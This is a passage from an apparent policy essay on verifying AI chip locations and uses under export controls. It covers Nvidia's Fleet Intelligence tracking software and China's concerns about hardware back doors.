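The Act would do very little to support the claim that a data centre serves only model M, behind filter F. It might help establish which country the chips are in, and Commerce could keep a register of their locations and users, which would be valuable for completeness. But the register is optional, and the requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so a foreign government could not use them to check an American company.

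### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might be infeasible, according to Eastland. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to comply with export rules.

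Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software includes an open-source program that collects readings on each server and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the software also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that components are genuine. Outsiders can read the program's code, which should make hidden surveillance harder, but they still have to trust Nvidia's chips and cloud service, and Nvidia decides on the updates.

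Nvidia's location verification tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

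A location check also can't show who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without importing any. The Commerce Department introduced rules on this kind of remote access on 19 November, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Enforcing them requires finding out who the customers are.

### China's suspicion of back doors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile states.

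Neither side could easily settle the matter, because no inspection can yet rule out a hidden function in such a chip. China may also have had commercial reasons for the accusation, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, even a government that doesn't believe the chips have a back door now can worry about a law that would let a rival require new features later.

The suspicion continued into 2026 but did not end Chinese demand. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) reported in July that parts of China's defence sector were still trying to buy products with Nvidia technology despite regulators' security concerns. In November, The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Beijing had been slow to approve purchases of the H200, a more powerful chip that the United States had cleared for sale, though the report doesn't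 attribute the delay to back doors. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling the H200 to China.

Including China in the certifying body or the signing quorum could in principle answer its objection, because Chinese experts would examine the mechanism and Chinese officials could help block an update. Huizenga's text gives foreign governments no such role. The American government would choose the mechanisms and decide when to strengthen them. That is reasonable for an export control, but it gives China little reason to accept the same chips as the basis for a treaty.
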